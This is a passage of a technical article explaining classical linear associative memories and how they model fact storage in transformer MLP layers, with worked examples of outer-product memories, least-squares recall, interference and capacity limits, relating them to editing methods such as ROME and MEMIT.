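# Classical linear associative memories as a model of how transformer MLPs store facts

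## What a transformer MLP computes and what the linear-memory model says of it

A linear associative memory is a single matrix that stores many pairs of vectors, each consisting of a key and a value. Multiplying the matrix by a key gives its value, exactly or approximately. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described such memories in 1972. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed that language models store facts about the world this way, in a component called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). The paper's editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), builds on this idea and replaces one fact by altering one matrix.

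A family of editing methods is based on this proposal. It includes MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* to write thousands of facts into a model at once, and *MuEdit* (2026). In theoretical work, researchers use the same kind of memory to work out how much a network can remember. Recent examples are *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) and *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026).

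### The parts of a transformer

A GPT-type transformer predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). A name often takes up several tokens. "Pietro Mennea", for example, splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

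At each token the network holds a vector, the running state (papers also write "hidden state" or "residual stream"). It begins as an embedding, a learned vector for that token, and each layer then adds two things to it:

h_new = h + a + m

Here a is the output of the layer's attention part and m is the output of its MLP. Attention moves information between tokens by forming a weighted combination of vectors computed at different positions. In GPT-2, each token can use only vectors from its own position and earlier ones. The MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the running state at the final token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

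The MLP is two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

m = W_proj σ(W_fc x)

The input x is the running state after the attention output has been added and the result rescaled by layer normalisation. (Some models, such as GPT-J, compute attention and the MLP in parallel, but this does not affect what follows.) The first matrix, W_fc, expands x into a longer vector, and the function σ is then applied to each entry separately. GPT-2 uses the GELU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. The results are the activations of the hidden neurons, and the output matrix W_proj maps them back to the length of the running state. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives the complete formula, which also adds one constant vector inside σ and another at the end. Most work on fact storage drops both vectors; the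 second is the same for every input, so it cannot help distinguish one fact from another.

GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, is small and old by now, but its dimensions are a useful reference because much of the evidence comes from it. It has 48 layers and a running state of 1,600 numbers. *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024) reports that each MLP has 6,400 hidden neurons. W_fc is therefore 6,400 by 1,600 and the output matrix W_proj is 1,600 by 6,400, with 10.24 million entries each. Across all layers, the MLP matrices contain about 983 million of the model's roughly 1.5 billion parameters, so if transformers store facts in their weights, most of the space for them is in the MLPs.

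### A fact as a triple

Researchers who study fact storage usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A collection of triples makes a knowledge graph, with entities as its points and relations as labelled arrows between them. To test whether a language model has the fact, a researcher writes a prompt that expresses the subject and the relation, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and checks whether "Seattle" is the likely next token.

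This is a narrow notion of knowledge. Each association runs in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a prompt running from Seattle to the Space Needle draws on a separate association, so changing the fact in both directions takes two edits. Triples can also imply one another. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, use the example of an academic advisor. If Alice is Bob's advisor, then Bob is Alice's advisee, whether or not any text states it. A memory made of separate pairs has no mechanism for keeping two such triples consistent. The ROME work covers only associations of this sort, not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

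### The linear-memory model

Take the Space Needle prompt again. In the early layers, attention gathers the parts of the name into the running state at the subject's last token, the one that completes "Needle". That position is the natural place for a lookup, since it is the only one within the name from which attention can reach the whole of it. An MLP in the middle layers then receives this state and computes its hidden activations. According to the linear-memory model, those activations are the key:

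k = σ(W_fc x), taken at the subject's last token

The output matrix turns the key into a value, v = W_proj k, and the layer adds v to the running state. In GPT-2 XL the key has 6,400 entries and the value 1,600. The value carries attributes of the subject, among them its city. Attention in later layers copies what it needs from there to the end of the prompt, where the prediction "Seattle" comes out. (Attention has keys and values of its own, which are different vectors and play no part in this.)

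One consequence is easy to miss. When the network processes "Needle", the words "is located in the city of" have not yet had any effect on that position, because attention only runs backwards. The key is therefore the same whether the prompt goes on to ask for the city, the height or the architect, and so is the value. A single value has to hold many attributes together, and picking out the right one falls to later layers. (If the sentence mentions the relation before the subject, the key can depend on it, which is already a complication for the idea of one key per subject.)

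There is decent evidence that attributes accumulate this way. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) converted the running state at the subject's last token into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man", the top of GPT-2's ranking included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark. In the later layers, close to half of the top fifty tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When the researchers switched off MLP and attention outputs in turn, they found that the early MLPs were the main source of this enrichment. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that some attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) later extract "basketball" from "Michael Jordan" even when the prompt is about which country he is from.

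Attention may do more than copy, though. When Geva, Bastings and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%, which fits the linear-memory model well. But they also found that the heads that extract the answer often encode mappings from subjects to attributes in their own weights. Some of the information needed to recall a fact would then lie outside any MLP's output matrix.

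Researchers first focused on middle-layer MLPs because of an experiment called causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the embeddings of the subject, which cut the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to about 8.5%. They then restored selected internal vectors from the run without noise. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. In some prompts an earlier subject token mattered instead, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

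Those MLP figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time. Restoring the output of one MLP alone had almost no effect, and Meng and colleagues inferred that the information builds up over several layers. This is slightly at odds with the idea that each fact is stored in one matrix. MEMIT accordingly treats a run of layers as a group of memories, each adding part of the value.

### What is definition and what is hypothesis

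Part of the linear-memory model is true of any MLP. The output matrix multiplies a vector of hidden activations and returns another vector, so calling the first a key and the second a value predicts nothing. The model also makes three empirical claims: the key identifies the subject and stays much the same across contexts, the value encodes properties of that subject, and the matrix fits all its stored pairs as a good linear memory would.

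MEMIT puts the last of these most sharply. Its derivation treats W_proj as the matrix that minimises the total squared recall error over the stored pairs:

W_proj = the W that minimises Σᵢ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖²

The linear-memory model rests on the explicit assumption that pretraining reaches the least-squares optimum, but there is no obvious reason why it should. Training adjusts all the weights together to predict the next token, without using a list of keys and values, and the keys themselves shift as W_fc and the earlier layers change. It is probably best to treat the least-squares claim as an approximation and judge it by how well it predicts which new pairs a researcher can write into the matrix and how much they damage the others.

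### The per-neuron reading

An older account of the MLP as a memory also speaks of keys and values, and means something different by them. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the columns of the output matrix. The MLP's output is then a weighted sum of columns, with the hidden activations as weights:

m = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + k₆₄₀₀w₆₄₀₀

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treats each hidden neuron as one memory cell. The neuron's row in the first matrix is its key, which is compared with the input. Its column in the output matrix is its value, and its activation sets how much of that value is added to the layer's output. A GPT-2 XL layer would have 6,400 such cells. In the linear-memory model, by contrast, the key is the whole list of 6,400 activations, and a fact is a pattern across all of them.

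Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested their reading on a 16-layer model with 4,096 hidden neurons per layer. They sampled 160 neurons and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average, such as fragments ending in "substitutes" or fragments about television shows. But a layer's output was usually a blend of many neurons' contributions. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top-ranked token in the layer's output was not the top-ranked token for any single neuron.

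Two facts can be edited separately even when no single neuron holds either one. Suppose an MLP has two hidden neurons, and that the Space Needle produces the activations (2, 1) while the Eiffel Tower produces (1, 2). Both neurons are active for both subjects, so a search for the neuron that holds either fact would fail, and changing only one column of the output matrix changes what the network recalls about both towers. Changing both columns together can alter one tower's value and leave the other's alone. Let d be the desired change in the Space Needle's value. Adding ⅔d to the first column and subtracting ⅓d from the second changes the Space Needle's value by 2 × ⅔d − 1 × ⅓d = d and the Eiffel Tower's by 1 × ⅔d − 2 × ⅓d = 0.

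The choice also affects how much a layer can hold. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which every pair of subject and attribute has three hidden neurons of its own, so one GPT-2 XL layer would have room for 2,133 pairs. The paper notes that more efficient constructions exist if the embeddings need not be orthogonal (at right angles to each other). In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) also criticize neuron-by-neuron storage because its capacity grows too slowly with the number of parameters to match that of language models.

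The per-neuron and linear-memory readings disagree about the unit in which a network stores a fact, but the per-neuron reading can still be right about individual neurons. A neuron might respond to towers in general while the combination of many neurons singles out one tower. Work on individual neurons continues, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

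The linear-memory model has also outlived the MLP design it started from. Many current language models use a gated MLP, in which a second expansion of the input multiplies the first, entry by entry:

m = B((Ax) ⊙ σ(Gx))

The sign ⊙ stands for that multiplication, and A, G and B are learned matrices. The key becomes the gated product, and B becomes the output matrix. *MuEdit* makes this extension explicitly. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same view to models that do not generate text from left to right.

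To test the model, we first take an ideal case, in which we store known key-value pairs in one matrix, by summing outer products or by least squares, and calculate how many pairs will fit. We then turn to a trained output matrix, which requires choosing keys and values and estimating the key covariance, a summary of how keys vary over ordinary text. A researcher can then write in a new fact and measure the interference between stored pairs. Next, we check the model's assumptions by asking whether each subject has one stable key and where trained MLPs depart from a linear memory. Finally, we assess all the evidence together.

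## Store pairs in one matrix: sums of outer products and least squares

The idea of storing many associations in one grid of connections is older than the two papers of 1972. In 1961 Karl Steinbuch described a "Lernmatrix" (learning matrix), a grid of switches between input lines and output lines. According to The Gradient's *Don't Forget About Associative Memories*, it seems to have influenced hardware first, with patents for associative memories appearing about the same time. By the late 1960s the hologram had become a popular analogy for human memory, because a holographic plate spreads each picture over its whole surface and still works when part of it breaks off. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued that other devices could improve on the features that made holograms attractive.

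Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, explained that such devices are hard to build because each location helps to hold several messages, rather than one as in an ordinary computer store, so the record of one message can distort another. Willshaw studied linear and nonlinear designs. A linear one, the Holophone, stored stretches of random noise and, when cued with part of a stretch, returned the rest with a poor signal-to-noise ratio. The designs that worked well were nonlinear and needed highly redundant messages. One of them, the Associative Net, handles only zeros and ones, and an output line becomes active when its summed input passes a threshold. Kaoru Nakano published another memory with binary units in 1972.

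In the same year, Kohonen and Anderson let each connection take any numerical value and made recall a plain matrix multiplication. Linear recall has the weakness that Willshaw found, but we need only ordinary matrix algebra to work out how large the errors are and how to reduce them.

### Summing outer products

Let keys and values be column vectors, and write kᵀ for a key turned into a row. The outer product v kᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of v times the j-th entry of k. Multiplying this matrix by the key gives back the value, scaled by the key's squared length:

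(v kᵀ) k = v (k · k) = ‖k‖² v

A correlation-matrix memory is the sum of one such matrix for each pair:

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

The name comes from Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points out that he used the terms keys and data for what later papers call keys and values. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at the same matrix from neuroscience. In his model, one group of neurons projects to another, and learning changes each connection in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. Donald Hebb had proposed a version of this rule in words in 1949, so recent papers call the result a Hebbian memory.

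Now multiply M by one of the stored keys, kⱼ. Each outer product contributes its value times the inner product of its key with kⱼ:

M kⱼ = ‖kⱼ‖² vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ, summing over all i other than j

The first term is the signal. The rest is interference, called "crosstalk" in the papers of the 1970s. Every other stored value contributes to the result by an amount that depends on how much its key overlaps with the presented key.

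If all the keys are orthogonal, every inner product in the sum is zero and the interference vanishes. If they also have equal length, dividing M by that squared length makes recall perfect for all pairs at once. If their lengths differ, each value comes back in the right direction, but values with long keys come back too large. *Storage and Processing of Information in Distributed Associative Memory Systems* (Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö, 1981) notes that this kind of perfect recall has a limit. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually orthogonal directions, so a memory whose keys have d entries can hold at most d such pairs.

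A small example shows what happens when keys overlap. Take two keys of length one, k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with the values v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). Writing a matrix row by row, the sum of the outer products is

M = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

The inner product of the keys is 0.6, so presenting k₁ gives (1, 0.6), which is v₁ plus 0.6 times v₂, and presenting k₂ gives (0.6, 1). The correct value is the larger component in both cases, which is enough to choose between v₁ and v₂. But each output also contains 0.6 times the wrong value, which is a large error if the value itself is needed.

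Anderson asked whether a memory could do better by storing something other than the key, adding v h(k)ᵀ for each pair, where h is some function of the key. When keys are uncorrelated, the average interference depends only on the length of h(k), while the signal is the inner product of k and h(k). For a given length, the signal is largest when h(k) points in the same direction as k. The plain outer product is therefore the best rule if each pair has to be stored without regard to the others. Without that restriction, a rule could use the overlap between the two keys in the example above to eliminate the interference.

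### How large the interference gets

To estimate the noise in a memory with many pairs, Anderson assumed that the entries of keys and values are uncorrelated with mean zero, and that all the vectors have the same squared length, which he called their power. If that power is one and each key has d entries, each entry has a variance of 1/d.

The inner product of two different keys is a sum of d products, each with mean zero and variance 1/d². Its own mean is therefore zero and its variance 1/d. Each of the other pairs adds its value multiplied by such a number, which has an expected squared length of 1/d. The contributions are uncorrelated, so their squared lengths add up, and for n stored pairs

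expected squared length of the interference ≈ n/d

The signal has a squared length of one, so the signal-to-noise ratio of recall is d/n. A fully connected memory with keys of 1,000 entries therefore returns as much noise as signal once it holds 1,000 pairs, which is consistent with Willshaw's low opinion of linear memories. Anderson's neurons did not all connect to one another. If each output neuron receives only r of the d inputs, the average runs over r products and the ratio falls to r/n.

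The outlook is much better if the task is only to recognise the right value. Take the inner product of the recalled vector with a candidate value. For the correct candidate the signal contributes one. The interference points in a more or less random direction among the dᵥ dimensions of the value space, and only its component along the candidate counts, which has a variance of n/(d dᵥ). The ratio is now

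d dᵥ / n

which is dᵥ times the ratio for recall. Anderson derived it for patterns associated with themselves, where the question is whether the memory has met a pattern before, but the arithmetic is the same for a candidate value. He also observed that a memory of this kind works better the larger it is.

At the dimensions of GPT-2 XL (6,400 for keys and 1,600 for values) the gap between the two ratios is wide. If one of its output matrices were a sum of 64,000 pairs with random keys, the ratio for recall would be 0.1, and a recalled vector would have ten times as much noise power as signal. The ratio for recognition would be 160, so the correct value would score about 12.6 standard deviations above the noise. A language model has to choose a token and has no need to reproduce a vector exactly, so recognition is probably closer to its task. (The sum is still some way from ideal here: *Sharp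 Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* and *Factual recall in linear associative memories* both put its capacity for top-1 retrieval at a quarter of what the best matrix can hold.)

Noise grows faster when one memory feeds another. Anderson considered a second matrix that takes the recalled value as its input and tests whether that value is one the second matrix has stored. When both matrices hold many pairs, the signal-to-noise ratio falls with the cube of the number of pairs.

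Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *TANSAR*, measured the interference numerically, using keys of 1,024 entries and random values, all of length one. For keys in random directions, the mean squared interference was 0.25 with 256 pairs, 1.00 with 1,024 and 4.00 with 4,096. Each value equals n/d, as Anderson's calculation predicts.

They then generated keys that were correlated in the way keys for related facts might be. All the keys shared one common direction, each also had a component along one of 64 "topic" directions, and the remainder was random. The average absolute overlap between two keys was only 0.047, but the interference rose to 1.13, 4.20 and 17.30 for the same three numbers of pairs, more than four times the earlier values. Interference depends on the squares of the inner products, so a minority of closely related keys causes most of it. Even in the worst of these cases,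 the correct value scored highest for 99.5% of the keys. Since these keys were artificial, the factor of four illustrates the effect but is little guide to its size in a real transformer.

Part of the extra interference comes from the direction that all the keys share. When Abdulla and colleagues subtracted the mean key from every key and rescaled the results to length one, the figure for 4,096 pairs dropped from 17.30 to 10.17. Anderson had dealt with the same problem by assuming that each neuron's activity was measured as a deviation from its resting level, so that the mean would be zero. An MLP has no such correction, and the GELU function never returns a number below about −0.17 but can return large positive ones, so the keys in a transformer are likely to share a component.

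### Partial keys and missing connections

Distributed memories were appealing partly because they were expected to tolerate damage to both the query and the store. Kohonen analysed the two cases separately.

A partial key can be used as a query by setting its unknown entries to zero. The signal is the value multiplied by the squared length of the known part. If the known entries carry 64% of the key's squared length, the value comes back at 64% of its strength. The interference is harder to predict, because orthogonal keys may not stay orthogonal when some entries are set to zero. For example, the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but they become identical when their second entries are set to zero.

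In the two-key example, suppose only the second entry of k₂ is available. Then M(0, 0.8) = (0, 0.64), which is the correct value at reduced strength, with no interference because (0, 0.8) is orthogonal to k₁. If only the first entry is available, M(0.6, 0) = (0.6, 0.36), and the wrong value is stronger than the correct one. How well a partial key works therefore depends on which entries are missing and how many.

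Anderson looked at distorted keys instead of incomplete ones. If the query has the same length as the stored key but makes an angle θ with it, the signal is multiplied by cos θ. In a recognition test, where the query also serves as the candidate, the score is multiplied by cos²θ, so it falls to half its maximum at 45 degrees. An unrelated query will hardly ever come within 45 degrees of the stored key, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

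Kohonen studied missing connections because the full matrix would be immensely large with many inputs, and he wanted to know whether a random sample of its entries would be enough. If the matrix stores one pair whose key consists only of +1 and −1, each output is the sum of the contributions from its remaining connections. This sum grows in proportion to the number of connections, while its random variation grows with the square root of that number, so the relative noise is roughly one over the square root of the number of connections. To keep the noise to 10%, each output needs about 100 connections, whether the key has a thousand entries or a million.

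Kohonen tested this in a computer simulation of a memory that associates patterns with themselves, so that any part of a pattern can serve as the key to the whole. The patterns were drawn on a grid of 140 input elements. The memory had 4,000 elements, each joining two randomly chosen input elements, whereas a complete matrix would have 140 × 140 = 19,600. He stored two binary patterns on top of each other, presented a key, and displayed outputs above 5.5 as ones and the rest as zeros. Keys that closely resembled a stored pattern recalled it with some pieces missing, and an unrelated key produced only minor interference.

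Kohonen attributed the gaps to the incomplete matrix. This is plausible because each element had about 29 incoming connections, so the square-root rule gives noise of nearly 20% even for a single pattern of +1s and −1s. The simulation is evidence that such a memory resists damage, but it provides almost no evidence about how much the memory can hold, because only two patterns were stored.

### Choosing the matrix by least squares

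By 1973 Kohonen's group in Helsinki had turned the problem round. Instead of fixing a storage rule and calculating its errors, they took all the pairs together and looked for the matrix with the smallest total error. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the values as the columns of V. The total squared error of a matrix W is

E(W) = Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − W kᵢ‖² = ‖V − WK‖²

At the minimum the derivative with respect to W is zero, which gives the normal equation:

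W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

(With Q for the keys, X for the values and M for the memory, as in the early papers, it reads MQQᵀ = XQᵀ.) The right-hand side is a familiar object, since VKᵀ is another way of writing the sum of the outer products of values and keys. The matrix KKᵀ on the left is the key covariance C. If the keys span all d dimensions, C has an inverse, and

W = V Kᵀ C⁻¹

Least squares therefore starts from the same sum as the correlation-matrix memory and corrects it for how the keys are spread. The method is ordinary linear regression, with the keys as predictors and the values as responses.

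When the keys do not span the whole space, C has no inverse and several matrices may share the smallest error. The pseudoinverse K⁺, a generalisation of the inverse that exists for every matrix, selects the smallest of them (the one whose squared entries have the lowest total). The general formula for the least-squares memory is

W = V K⁺

Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö state the main theorem. If the keys are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the matrix W = VK⁺ recalls every value exactly. Otherwise, it gives the best least-squares approximation. Recall is exact for independent keys because K⁺ = (KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ, so WK = V(KᵀK)⁻¹KᵀK = V.

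Independence is a much weaker condition than orthogonality. Up to d keys drawn at random from a continuous distribution are practically certain to be independent but not orthogonal. The limit is still d pairs, but reaching it no longer requires specially arranged keys.

For the two keys of the example, the least-squares matrix is

W = [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]]

It sends k₁ to (1, 0) and k₂ to (0.6 − 0.6, 1) = (0, 1), with no interference. The first row, which produces the first output entry, is orthogonal to k₂, and the second row is orthogonal to k₁, so each row responds only to the component of one key that is orthogonal to the other.

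Least squares makes the output more sensitive to noise in the query. Both rows of W have length 1.25, compared with 1 for the rows of M, so any random error in the query comes out 25% larger. For two keys of length one at an angle θ, the rows of W have length 1/sin θ. If the overlap between the keys were 0.99 instead of 0.6, W would magnify errors about sevenfold. Least squares can therefore separate very similar keys only if the queries match the stored keys very closely. It can also add interference when the query is only part of a key. Given only the second entry of k₂, W returns (−0.6, 1), although the plain sum had no interference for that query.

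The sum is also easier to maintain. Anyone who knows a pair can remove it by subtracting its outer product, whereas in a least-squares memory every pair affects how the matrix stores the others.

Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö demonstrated the method on photographs of faces. They used five pictures of each of ten people, taken from angles between −45 and +45 degrees, as keys. The value for each person was a vector with a one in that person's position and zeros elsewhere. When they presented pictures taken from an angle that was not stored, the largest output entry identified the right person in both cases they illustrate. In another demonstration they stored 100 faces, each associated with itself, and recovered approximate versions of the originals from incomplete or noisy pictures. They report no error rates, so the demonstrations don't establish how reliable the method is, but they show that a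 linear memory can work with real, strongly correlated keys.

### When there are too many keys

If we add a third pair to the example, with key k₃ = (0, 1) and value v₃ = (−1, 0), no matrix can store all three pairs exactly. Three keys in two dimensions cannot be linearly independent, and here k₂ = 0.6 k₁ + 0.8 k₃. Any matrix that recalls v₁ and v₃ exactly must therefore send k₂ to 0.6 v₁ + 0.8 v₃ = (−0.2, 0), but v₂ is (0, 1).

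The sum is now M = [[1, −1], [0.6, 0.8]]. For least squares, the key covariance is C = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 1.64]], its inverse is [[0.82, −0.24], [−0.24, 0.68]], and multiplying M by this inverse gives

W = [[1.06, −0.92], [0.30, 0.40]]

The two matrices recall the following vectors:

| Key | Correct value | Recalled by the sum | Recalled by least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (1.06, 0.30) |
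| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (−0.2, 1) | (−0.10, 0.50) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.8) | (−0.92, 0.40) |
| Total squared error | | 1.04 | 0.52 |

Least squares halves the total error, but it no longer recalls any of the three values exactly. Its squared error on the second pair is 0.26, compared with 0.04 for the sum, because minimising the total error can increase the error on individual pairs.

Top-1 retrieval takes the inner product of each recalled vector with all three values and selects the value with the highest score. For the second key under least squares, the scores are −0.10, 0.50 and 0.10, so the correct value is selected. Both least squares and the sum of outer products retrieve the correct value for all three keys, but least squares does so with a wider margin. The smallest gap between the correct value's score and the next highest is 0.4 under least squares and 0.2 under the sum,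 where the third key gives its own value a score of 1 and v₂ a score of 0.8. A memory can therefore retrieve the correct value for every key without reproducing any of the values exactly.

### Reaching the same matrix by gradient descent

The formula for W requires all the pairs at once and a matrix inversion, neither of which is plausible for a brain or a network in training. In *An Adaptive Associative Memory Principle*, Kohonen (1974) showed that learning procedures related to gradient descent also lead to a memory with optimal selectivity.

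Gradient descent on the squared error repeats the update

W ← W + α (V − WK) Kᵀ

where α is a small step size. Starting from W = 0, the first step gives αVKᵀ, which is the correlation-matrix memory times a constant. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, make this point about linear attention, a cheaper variant of attention that keeps the keys and values of a text as a running sum of outer products. They describe it as a single gradient step towards a least-squares memory, or equivalently as least squares under the crude assumption that C is the identity matrix.

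Further steps add further corrections:

W = α V Kᵀ [ I + (I − αC) + (I − αC)² + … ]

If α is small enough, the series converges to the least-squares matrix. Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö give the same series for patterns associated with themselves, with the correlation matrix as its zeroth term. In the two-key example with α = 1, the error in each recalled value is 0.6 after one step, 0.36 after two, 0.216 after three and below 0.01 after ten.

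Gradient descent can also take the pairs one at a time. The update is then called the delta rule, or the Widrow-Hoff rule:

W ← W + β (v − Wk) kᵀ

The delta rule also adds an outer product, but the value in that product is only the difference between what the memory should return and what it already returns. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* points out that presenting a pair the matrix already recalls correctly therefore changes nothing, whereas under the plain sum presenting it twice would double its strength.

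One pass through the data is not enough if keys overlap. Suppose the delta rule stores the first pair of the example and then the second, with β = 1. The matrix now recalls v₂ exactly, but for k₁ it returns (0.64, 0.6), because correcting the second pair has disturbed the first. A second pass brings this to about (0.87, 0.22), and the error goes on shrinking by the same factor of 0.36 with each pass. Wang and colleagues also note that a single pass favours the most recent pairs. (Placing one new pair in a full memory with as little disturbance as possible is the problem that ROME's rank-one edit addresses.)

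These results partly explain why a trained output matrix might resemble a least-squares memory, because gradient descent can reach the least-squares solution without explicitly inverting a matrix. However, a transformer in training has no fixed list of keys and values to fit.

Gradient descent is slow in directions where the keys vary little, so a training run of limited length may leave the matrix closer to the sum than to least squares in those directions. The initial matrix also matters, because training does not change how it acts on directions orthogonal to every training key. This does not affect the stored pairs, but the matrix may produce arbitrary outputs for new keys that point in those directions.

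### When the two procedures agree

Least squares multiplies the sum by C⁻¹, so the two procedures differ only by a constant factor whenever C is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that the keys are spread equally in every direction. For n keys of length one in d dimensions, the diagonal entries of C add up to n. Perfectly even keys therefore have C = (n/d) I and

W = (d/n) M

A constant factor does not change which value scores highest, so for top-1 retrieval the two memories are then the same.

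Random keys come close to this when there are many more of them than dimensions. The eigenvalues of C measure how much of the key set lies along each of its principal directions. For large random sets, their range is approximately

(n/d)(1 − √(d/n))² to (n/d)(1 + √(d/n))²

With 100 keys per dimension, the eigenvalues range from 81% to 121% of their average, so least squares has little to correct. With four keys per dimension, they range from 25% to 225%. For 4,096 random keys in 1,024 dimensions, where the average eigenvalue is 4, Abdulla and colleagues measured a largest eigenvalue of 8.9, close to the predicted 9.

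The gain from least squares can be worked out for random values. Recall under least squares is WK = V K⁺K, where K⁺K is a projection (a matrix that leaves a product unchanged if applied twice). Its diagonal entries say how much of each value survives in its own recall, and they average d/n. Call such an entry h. In a projection, the squared entries of any row add up to the diagonal entry of that row, so the signal has power h² and the interference h − h². If every h is close to the average, the signal-to-noise ratio is

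h² / (h − h²) = d / (n − d)

The plain sum with random keys has a ratio of about d/n. With 100 keys per dimension, the ratio is 1/99 for least squares and 1/100 for the sum, a negligible difference. With two keys per dimension, it is 1 for least squares and 1/2 for the sum. At one key per dimension or fewer, least squares has no interference, while the sum still has a lot. So for evenly spread keys, least squares is worth the extra work mainly when there are few keys per dimension.

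Least squares also helps when keys are correlated, however many there are. Abdulla and colleagues prove that no set of n keys of length one can bring the mean squared interference of the sum below n/d − 1, assuming orthogonal or random values. The interference depends on the sum of the squared eigenvalues of C. The eigenvalues always add up to n, and there are at most d of them, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. The plain sum therefore works best for keys that make the eigenvalues equal, and least squares gives no improvement for those keys.

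For 4,096 keys in 1,024 dimensions, this lower limit is 3. Interference was 4.00 for random keys and 17.30 for the artificially correlated keys. The largest eigenvalue for the correlated keys was 185.1, about 46 times the average, and its square made up a little under half of the sum of squared eigenvalues.

We can compare squared errors by scaling the sum by the best constant factor and normalizing the error so that a memory returning only zeros scores 1. With signal power 1 and interference e, the rescaled sum has an error of e/(1 + e), which is 0.80 for the random keys and 0.95 for the correlated ones. Least squares has an expected error of 1 − d/n = 0.75 in both cases, because with random values, correlation between the keys doesn't affect the error as long as the keys span the whole space. Least squares therefore reduces squared error slightly for random keys and considerably for correlated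 ones. There was very little room to improve top-1 retrieval, since the plain sum already ranked the correct value first for 99.5% of the correlated keys.

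## Work out how many pairs the matrix can hold

The number of pairs a matrix can hold depends on how recall is tested. A d × d matrix can recall arbitrary values exactly for at most d keys. If the correct value only has to score higher than the other candidates, the limit rises to the order of d²/log n pairs, where n is the number of pairs and log is the natural logarithm. For d = 1,600, the length of GPT-2 XL's running state, the limit for exact recall is 1,600 pairs, while the best matrix for choosing among candidates holds about 110,000.

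Choosing among candidates is called top-1 retrieval, and a matrix succeeds on a key if the key's own value scores highest. Unless we say otherwise, capacity below means the largest n for which a matrix can succeed on all n keys at once. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that choosing from a fixed list, instead of matching a vector exactly, raises the capacity from roughly d to roughly d². The Hopfield network, a memory model from 1982, has to reproduce its stored patterns, and it holds only about 0.14d of them.

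*Factual recall in linear associative memories* gives a quick argument for the form of the limit, but not for its constant factor. A matrix unrelated to the stored pairs ranks the correct value first for a given key with probability 1/n. If the n keys were independent, it would do so for all of them with probability n⁻ⁿ, or e^(−n log n). Despite these odds, a matrix with d² adjustable entries can be fitted to all n pairs as long as n log n is not much larger than d².

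### Why the limit contains a logarithm

To find the constant, draw n keys and n values at random, giving each vector d independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, so that its length is close to one. Store the pairs in a correlation-matrix memory M. The correct score is then about one, and the interference in any score has the variance n/(d dᵥ) from Anderson's calculation for recognition, which is n/d² when keys and values have equally many entries. Wrong scores therefore spread around zero with a standard deviation of

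σ = √n / d

One competitor would rarely get as high as the correct score, but there are n − 1 of them. A Gaussian variable exceeds t standard deviations with a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2). Among n such variables, we expect about one to get that far when n e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 log n). The strongest wrong score is therefore about σ√(2 log n). Setting it equal to the correct score gives √(2n log n)/d = 1, or

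d² = 2n log n

For d = 1,600, the solution is n ≈ 110,000. At that n, σ is 0.207 and the strongest competitor's score is about 4.8 standard deviations above zero, which equals one.

### How much the sum of outer products holds

This calculation treats the correct score as fixed, but in a correlation-matrix memory it contains interference too, with the same standard deviation σ. Among n keys, the unluckiest has a correct score of about 1 − σ√(2 log n), and it still has to beat a competitor at about σ√(2 log n). Passing for every key therefore requires 2σ√(2 log n) < 1, which is the same as

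d² > 8n log n

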